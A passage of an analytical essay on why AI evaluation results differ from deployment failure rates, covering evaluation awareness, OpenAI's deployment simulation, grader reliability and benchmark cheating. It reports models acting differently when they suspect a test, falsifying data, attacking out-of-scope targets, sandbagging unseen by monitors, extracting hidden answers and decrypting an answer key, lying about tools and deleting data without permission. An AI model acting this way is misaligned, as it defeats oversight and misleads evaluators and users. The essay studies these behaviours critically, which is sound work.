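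Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its fixes accepted would score 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points lower than the automatic grader's, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply that, on average, about 58 percent of the models' fixes passed the tests and maintainers would have accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

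Reweighting can't remove the gap between the benchmark score and the rate at which maintainers accept the code, because both come from the same fixes to the same problems. The maintainers and the grader use different criteria for failure. A developer who wants to know how often code passes tests can use the benchmark score, but one who wants to know how often a project will accept the code needs a different grader.

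An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found an even starker contrast on 18 problems from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38 percent of the time, but METR's staff judged that none of the 15 fixes they reviewed was ready to merge. A person would have needed an average of about 26 minutes to finish each of the four that had passed the tests, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers typically needed for the whole job. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation. With so few cases, the 38 percent has a margin of error of 19 points either way, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

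The 2026 study is larger, but METR lists several reasons not to read it as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually respond to a maintainer's comments and try again. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and newer models may do better.

The adjustment is also uncertain. With only 47 human fixes, the 68 percent baseline has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars leave out. Moving the baseline by that much changes the gap to about 20 or 27 points, so it remains large. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human fixes, since their projects had already merged them. If that made the maintainers more lenient towards those fixes, METR's adjusted gap is too large.

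Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR checked 27 problems for this and found it in only one. The tests therefore seem to have been too lenient far more often than too strict, at least by the maintainers' standards.

### A dispute over election answers

The system that evaluators test may also differ from the one people use. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported a dispute over such a difference for NPR the day before the US midterms. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9 percent of answers about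 how to vote in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had asked Claude some of the questions through its API, the interface for software developers, so some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises both positions.

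Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because deployment includes the instructions and safeguards around the model. Anthropic also said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its replies to requests for voting advice. But it said only that safeguards may have been missing, and didn't show that the website gave more accurate answers. The nonprofit's comparison is better evidence on that point. However, it was internal, so outsiders can't judge how many questions it covered or who graded the answers.

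Researchers could settle the matter with a fairly small experiment: ask the same 200 questions through the API and the website on the same day, and have people grade the answers without knowing where each came from. If Claude were wrong 33 percent of the time through the API and 20 percent on the website, the difference would be about three standard errors. Using the same questions in both places would probably make the comparison even more precise than that.

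The test may have had a mix difference too. The researchers used real searches, taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, but people may ask a chatbot longer questions with more detail about their situation. The chatbots also did worse in Spanish, giving no usable answer to 32 percent of voting questions, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. An evaluator who treated voting questions as one kind would get the wrong rate if the set had too few Spanish questions, but could fix this by treating each language as its own kind.

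The failure rate also depends on how strictly the graders define an error. An outdated or inaccurate fact appeared in 13.9 percent of the answers, but only 5.9 percent of the answers could have misled a voter, for example by making someone miss a deadline. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports another study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That figure includes incomplete answers, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the lower ones.

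NPR also ran its own test, in which reporters posed as three voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but four produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts, often when the supposed voter claimed to be in a hurry. OpenAI said the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That would be a good objection if NPR had estimated a failure rate, but it was looking for examples of failure, and the four chatbots' lists are real examples.

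Anthropic reported that requests for help deciding how to vote made up about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude in a week in September. That is roughly one in fifty of the conversations about elections or voting. But Anthropic later found that people were much more likely to ask for this help in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. An average over all election questions would therefore understate how often Claude gets these requests when voters know little about the candidates.

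## When the model can tell that it is being tested

Unlike a galaxy, a language model may recognise from a test's content that it is being tested. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, it will fail less often than it would on identical requests from real users. This difference arises within each kind of request, so reweighting the kinds can't correct it.

### Recognising a test and reacting to it

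Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise when it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. They can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to see whether it mentions unprompted that it might be in a test. Or they can check whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

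These measurements can give very different results. A model might identify tests reliably when asked but never consider the possibility while working on a task. It might mention that it could be in a test and behave as usual, or change its behaviour without mentioning anything.

Recognition makes a measured failure rate wrong only if it changes behaviour. If suspicion is the only relevant difference between test and real conversations, then

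real rate − measured rate = (share of test conversations that raise suspicion − share of real ones that do) × (failure rate without suspicion − failure rate with it)

Suppose a model suspects a test in 40 percent of test conversations and 1 percent of real ones, and fails 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 3 percent when it doesn't. Its failure rate is then 2.2 percent in testing and 2.98 percent in real use. The gap of 0.78 percentage points is the difference in how often it suspects a test (0.39) multiplied by the difference in failure rates (2 points). If the model failed equally often whether or not it suspected a test, the gap would be zero even if it recognised every test.

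### How easily GPT-5.2 recognised tests

Williams and colleagues measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on real ChatGPT conversations and on several traditional tests. The tests included alignment tests, which check for unwanted behaviour such as deception or cheating, and capability tests such as SWE-bench and AIME.

The method for the first measurement came from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. Other monitors read the chain of thought for signs that the model suspected an alignment test or was reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee its work.

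| Measurement | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labelled the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model reasoned about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector does the same job as the classifiers that evaluators can train to compare a test set with real use. Its results imply a total variation distance of at least 98.9 − 5.4 = 93.5 percent, so these tests look very different from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The detector relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

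Private tests were as easy to identify as public ones, so the detector didn't need to have seen a test to identify it. Designers can remove the cues they know about, but Williams and colleagues warn that even small mismatches with real use can reveal a test.

The measured rate of recognition depends heavily on the method, as the first two rows of the table show. The detector recognised nearly every alignment test, but the model mentioned that it might be in a test in at most about a quarter of them. The detector had an easier job, because it saw the whole transcript and had only one question to answer. A model in the middle of a task has less information, and its task doesn't require it to answer that question. But the model may also recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, so the true rate of recognition could be well above the rate in the second row.

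Williams and colleagues also measured the three rates on simulated conversations, in which the model writes a new reply to a real user's past messages. Each rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. The detector therefore labelled at most about 14 percent of the simulated conversations as tests.

### What developers reported in autumn 2026

Newer models show more signs of awareness, even in simulations built from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks that the company's employees had given to Codex. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76 percent. Several models produced those conversations, so some of the gap may come from differences between the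 models rather than flaws in the simulation.

Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks and Sol received 73. To check whether the awareness in their reasoning could account for this difference, suppose that neither model misbehaved when it suspected a test, and that without suspicion each would have misbehaved as often on those tasks as on the rest. Astra would then have received 34/0.904, or about 38 flags, and Sol 73/0.972, or about 75, so the gap would hardly change. OpenAI left out every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Neither calculation can correct for awareness that the models didn't express.

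Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found higher rates in its artificial scenarios. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41.1 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the first setting. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100.

Astra said it was being tested in 50.6 percent of the tests. If those were the only tests it recognised, and it never misbehaved in them, recognition would have cut its measured rate of misbehaviour roughly in half. That is far too little to explain a rate about 200 times lower than Sol's. But if Astra recognised 99 percent of the tests, many of them without saying so, its true rate could be 100 times the measured one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour don't provide substantial evidence about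 Astra's alignment either way, citing Astra's high awareness of being tested and Apollo's own short testing period. That seems right, because nobody knows how often Astra recognised a test without saying so.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's November system card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognise tests every time unless OpenAI changes course. The published rates don't show that, but it is a sensible assumption when designing a safety test, because wrongly assuming that a model is unaware could have serious consequences.

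Anthropic looks for awareness of testing in the model's internal activity as well as in its text. An investigator uses tools to read that activity, and a judge scores how strongly the results connect awareness to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored above Anthropic's threshold in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a developer can't correct a failure rate using only the share of transcripts in which awareness influenced some choice.

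We can't rank the two companies' models by these percentages, because the companies measured different things. The increases within each company's results are better evidence. A fall in expressed awareness would be harder to interpret, because training can change what models write in their reasoning. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong post, suggests that this may have happened to two Claude models after Anthropic accidentally let their reasoning affect their training rewards.

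### Does awareness change behaviour?

Comparing a model's suspicious and unsuspicious replies can't show whether suspicion changes its behavior. An extreme or contrived request may both raise suspicion and make failure more likely, so a model could fail more often when suspicious even if suspicion had no effect. Researchers therefore need to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same.

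The easiest way to check whether a model behaves differently in a test is to tell it that it is in one. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, did this by adding a sentence to the start of every prompt. Bias fell in almost every model, usually by a lot. This shows that the models could behave differently when they believed they were in a test. But the sentence also said that the test was about their behaviour, which may have worked as an instruction to be careful. Most of the models showed little sign of suspecting a test without the sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that such suspicion distorted the original results.

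Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment on covert behaviour, where a model secretly does something it shouldn't. Covert behaviour became more common when the researchers removed passages about being in a test, and less common when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. The effect was clear but partial. The speaker suggests that models may weigh several considerations at once, or that deleting the visible passages may leave some awareness behind.

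*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. It cites tests with results like those in the talk, and notes that a model may therefore seem safer after training against deception partly because it has become better at recognising tests. But it also cites a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which found that expressed awareness had only a limited effect on benchmark behaviour. The study compared replies with and without expressed awareness, and inserted reasoning into open-weight models.

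These results don't necessarily conflict, because the effect probably depends on the model and on what the test involves. A model has more reason to react to a possible observer when the test gives it an incentive to hide something than when it is answering an ordinary question. In another study that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites, researchers trained models on artificial documents describing how evaluations are designed. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks, but their reasoning didn't mention a test, so an evaluator who searched only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

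Awareness can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger it poses in deployment.

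However, OpenAI's account of these tests gives a good reason not to dismiss them. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. A model that is reckless whenever it believes a situation is fake can cause real harm when it is mistaken. The institute is running further experiments to find out how much this belief affects Astra's actions.

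Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude may say that it suspects a test, but should behave as if the consequences may be real. The guidance aims to stop awareness of a test from changing Claude's behaviour. If this worked perfectly, the two failure rates in the formula above would be equal, and recognisable tests would do no harm.

### Can capability tests be recognised safely?

Recognising a test seems less important when the test measures ability, because a model that knows it is sitting a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) presented the same kinds of mathematics tasks to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as either an exam or a real-world request. The exam version led to longer reasoning but didn't consistently improve accuracy. The result comes from only one model, but it shows that a model can respond to the look of a test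 without getting a better score.

This defence works only if solving the task is the best way to get a high score. Models may also reason about what the grader will check, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test or in deployment. A model that writes code only to pass the checks it expects may do the same for a real user who wants code that works.

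In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard software for running agents. In some tasks, Sol exploited flaws in the test environment to learn about hidden tests or extract the expected answer.

How we count cheating can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes another 20 by cheating and fails the other 30. Its score is 70 percent if we count the cheating as success, 50 percent if we count it as failure, and 62.5 percent (50/80) if we leave those 20 tasks out. We can't tell from any of these figures how many of the 20 tasks the model could have solved honestly.

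Sometimes a model cheats after working out which test it is taking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. After ordinary searches failed, the model inferred that it was in an evaluation, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on two questions and failed in 16 other attempts. The two successes change the score by less than 0.2 percentage points, but routine use of this strategy could make the score meaningless.

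A model might also do badly on purpose, which would be a serious problem for tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it. A low score and a chain of thought with no sign of deliberate underperformance therefore aren't enough to show that the model lacks an ability. The finding doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to.

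## Predicting failure rates before release and checking them afterwards

A developer can't list every way an evaluation set might differ from real use, but the differences that matter all make the failure rate in testing differ from the failure rate in deployment. The most direct test is therefore to predict the deployment rate from the evaluation set, write the prediction down, and measure the real rate after release.

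OpenAI predicts failure rates before release by replaying real past conversations through a new model, a method it calls deployment simulation. Astronomers similarly put simulated surveys, called mock catalogues, through the same measurements as the real survey. Unlike astronomers, who will never see the rest of the universe, a developer can check its predictions against the deployment within weeks.

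### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
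4. The researchers fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same grading procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user has discussed a tax form with GPT-5.2 and then asks one more question. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 sees the whole conversation, including GPT-5.2's replies, and answers only that last question. The simulation therefore can't show how users would have responded to GPT-5.4's answer. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

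They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, with the exclusions described earlier. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, with GPT-5 Thinking grading the replies. Eleven categories were mainly disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine mainly forms of misalignment, such as lying about tools.

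### Forecasts made after release but before the results

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. They first looked at the measured failure rates on 21 April.

The team calls the April forecasts "outcome-blinded" because none of its members had seen the results they were predicting. Blinding prevents researchers from adjusting a forecast to fit a known answer. The update changed the predicted rates but left the categories, the measurement period and the statistical tests as they were. The April forecasts are still weaker than forecasts made before release, because the team could have learned something about GPT-5.4 from six weeks of public use. They also came too late to help anyone decide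 whether to release the model.

### Simulation against Challenging Prompts

The researchers compared their forecasts with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real requests chosen for their difficulty, which covers nine of the 20 categories. A developer might hope that a model that does worse on this set will also do worse with users.

In those nine categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84 percent of such changes. The 92 percent figure pools three releases, although Williams and colleagues' forum announcement gives it as a result for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases and Challenging Prompts in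 two.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts comes from only five of them. Three of the five cases involved extremism, where every model had a perfect score on Challenging Prompts. The scores therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. That is a weakness of the set, but the extremism rates are also uncertain, because a rate of 2 per 100,000 in a sample of 200,000 is only four conversations. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7.

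A developer also doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so it is more useful to check the simulation's predictions of large changes. In the published rates for these nine categories, the simulation predicted 12 changes of at least 1.5 times. The direction was right in 10, and the real change was that large in 7. A predicted large change is therefore worth investigating, but the predicted size is unreliable.

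The researchers also turned the Challenging Prompts scores into predicted rates by fitting a line for each category, relating three earlier models' scores to their real failure rates. A line fitted to so few points can be very inaccurate. GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation predicted 12.0. Overall, the simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

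### Simulation against assuming that nothing changes

A developer can also forecast without running any test, by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. This turned out to be harder to beat. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
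| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it doubts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did well in the first four rows and worse than the old rates in the last three.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. Almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the real rates, though, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, and both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior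 before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

For their main test, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real results. If the real rate is *p* and the forecast is *q*, and both are small, the penalty for a wrong forecast is roughly

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) − (*p* − *q*)

The penalty is zero for a perfect forecast and gives common behaviours more weight. The old rate for lying about tools was too low by a factor of 3.2, which gives a penalty of 0.00097. The old rate for extremism was too low by a factor of 5, but the penalty is only 0.00004 because extremism is so rare.

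The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three (p = 0.66). The forecasts registered in March did no better (p = 0.64).

Three categories largely decided the result. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools, but lost more on doubtful facts and calculator hacking combined. Without doubtful facts, it would come out ahead on average. OpenAI says its grader for that category is less precise, which is an argument for leaving it out, but researchers register their tests in advance so that nobody can drop an inconvenient category afterwards.

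The researchers also found that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for doubtful facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. They deserve credit for reporting the error, since correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

The simulation predicted failure rates better than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Some difference is expected, because the old rate is a nearly perfect forecast when little has changed. The simulation is more useful as a warning that a rate may have changed than as a better estimate of every rate.

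### Finding a problem and then underestimating it

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is good evidence that replaying ordinary conversations can uncover a failure nobody thought to test for. But it is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it.

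The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. At that rate, they would expect about 20 examples in 700,000 conversations, and fewer than 10 would be very unlikely. The conclusion depends on their assumption that the audit catches every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least 10 times.

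The simulation was much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied a drop of about 85% from GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

### Changed conversations or an unfaithful simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of deployment. The researchers separated these causes by running a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to the openings of its own real conversations instead of GPT-5.2's.

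Suppose a behaviour has these rates per 100,000:

- 10 when GPT-5.4 replies to old conversations in the simulation
- 12 when it replies to new conversations in the simulation
- 36 in real use

The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 12/10 = 1.2. The remaining factor of 36/12 = 3 comes from the simulation, because the model and the mix of conversations are the same in both rates. Together they make the forecast 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 times too low. If the real rate had been 10, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have been exactly right by luck.

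This resembles the split between a mix difference and a within-kind difference. The within-kind difference was the larger problem here, at least for the worst forecasts. If the simulation had been perfectly faithful, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. Tools are another likely cause, because a simulated search may not return what a real one would. Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, so it makes sense that it was especially hard to predict.

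The result is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. However, the split comes from one pair of similar models. A release that changed how people use ChatGPT could make the error from changed conversations much larger.

Older conversations may also be a poor guide even when the model stays the same. The researchers found that a typical category's rate varied more from week to week within one release than between neighbouring releases. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions during the release. Still, the finding suggests that developers should use the most recent conversations they have.

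### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over the internet hundreds of times in one task. The files may have changed since the original task, and an untested model with real access could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The original conversation helps the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection, which matter because models often misbehave when a tool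 fails unexpectedly.

These additions explain why the AI judge could hardly tell real endings from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5 percent of the time with all the additions, but only 11.6 percent of the time with a basic simulator. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

The judge's failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers improved the simulator over eight rounds by testing it against this kind of judge. They also improved the judge. OpenAI used a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, for its next two major releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), that judge wrongly chose the simulated ending 42 percent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI gives 42.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. By the formula for classifiers given earlier, 58 percent accuracy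 implies a total variation distance of at least 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 16 percent. We can't tell from these results whether the simulations got worse or the judge got better.

### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were off by a mean factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat simulations also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

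Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. When the researchers hid the chain of thought from the grader, the mean error of predictions from WildChat in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll studied five models and 19 categories in their June post, so their figures are not directly comparable with the paper's. They found that 95 percent of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. With a predicted rate of 10 failures per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not to set a precise limit on harm.

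Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. It is hard to know how literally to take that figure, because they also report a mean error of only a factor of 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include all six. The two figures must use different measures, and a few very large errors may account for most of the factor of 37. But predictions for the six categories were also significantly worse under their other scoring method, and WildChat contains few conversations of this type.

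They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 flagged any behaviour it judged misaligned in the replies to 10,000 prompts. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. However, there were no real failure rates from the other companies to check either method against, and both may mostly reflect how good a model is in general.

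### OpenAI grading OpenAI

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, and compare this to "marking its own homework". Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

The main forecasts have a related problem, because the same grader measures both the simulation and the real conversations. Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies and the grader misses half the cases. It would flag about 20 per 100,000 both in a good simulation and after release. The forecast would look perfect, although both numbers were half the true rate. Williams and colleagues therefore tested whether they could predict what their graders would report, not whether the graders were right.

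OpenAI validated the graders for earlier system cards, but they still make mistakes. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's low score on one test of hateful content came from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow. Some graders depend on the model's chain of thought to judge whether the model meant to deceive. If a future model revealed less in its reasoning, its measured rate of deception could fall in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast would still look accurate.

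Outside experts could check the graders by reading a random sample of conversations, including some that the graders passed. If they read only flagged conversations, they would find false alarms but no missed failures.

### Forecasts for later models

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, it called its simulation experimental and warned that some estimates had significant biases. In July, it changed how it forecasts GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour and began comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that faults affecting both equally cancel out.

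Correcting for the simulation's error on an earlier model can improve a forecast. For harassment, the simulation predicted 36.5 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, far below the real rate of 63.4. It had also been too low for GPT-5.2, predicting 37.6 when the real rate was 56.0. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates (36.5/37.6 = 0.97) gives a forecast of 54 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the real rate.

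OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average. It found only two significant changes in individual categories, a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40 percent in harmful mental health responses. It used a lenient threshold of p = 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories, so about one comparison in ten would look significant even if nothing had changed.

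OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations to check how faithful the simulation was. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures leave out error caused by changes in the conversations, so they don't show how accurate a forecast for a new model would be.

OpenAI did not compare its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. It says the comparison would have been unfair because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime. The harassment rates suggest how large the changes were. In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy about 56 times per 100,000 replies. In July, it estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and reported no significant difference between the two models in that category. Most of the apparent drop must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

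A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old grading procedure and running it once more on real conversations after release, even if a better one is available by then. OpenAI says it will prioritise being able to check its forecasts in future.

OpenAI partly checked its simulation against its own employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation had predicted that in coding tasks the model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's monitoring of employees' use showed an increase of similar size.

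### Work outside OpenAI

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a related method. Anthropic replayed transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code, and found the new model less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison can show which model behaves better on the same tasks. To test whether the transcripts are a fair sample of deployment, Anthropic would also have to predict a failure rate and compare it with the rate after release.

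An independent group could repeat the WildChat simulation today with any model it can access, but it would need the developer's help to check its predictions. The group could publish its forecasts and grading instructions before release. Afterwards, the developer could run the same grader on its private logs and report only the totals, so it wouldn't have to hand over any conversations. An auditor with access to the logs could check that the developer had sampled them at random.

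## Rare failures, new uses and regions no sample reaches

A random sample of last month's conversations can be fair and still miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, or a use that people will invent next month. Cosmologists have a similar problem because, however many galaxies they record, they can only observe the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach Earth.

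### Looking inside the light cone

Our past light cone contains every event that could have affected us by now through a signal no faster than light. Telescopes mostly show us the cone's surface, where each galaxy appears as it was when its light set out. Each galaxy's earlier history lies inside the cone, and light from that time has already passed us.

*Testing homogeneity with the fossil record of galaxies* (Heavens, Jimenez and Maartens, 2011) discusses indirect ways to look inside. One uses distant hot gas, whose electrons scatter some of the cosmic microwave background (CMB) towards Earth. If the gas is moving relative to the CMB, the scattered light arrives slightly warmer or cooler, which astronomers call the kinematic Sunyaev-Zel'dovich effect. They can use it to learn something about how the CMB looks from the gas's position.

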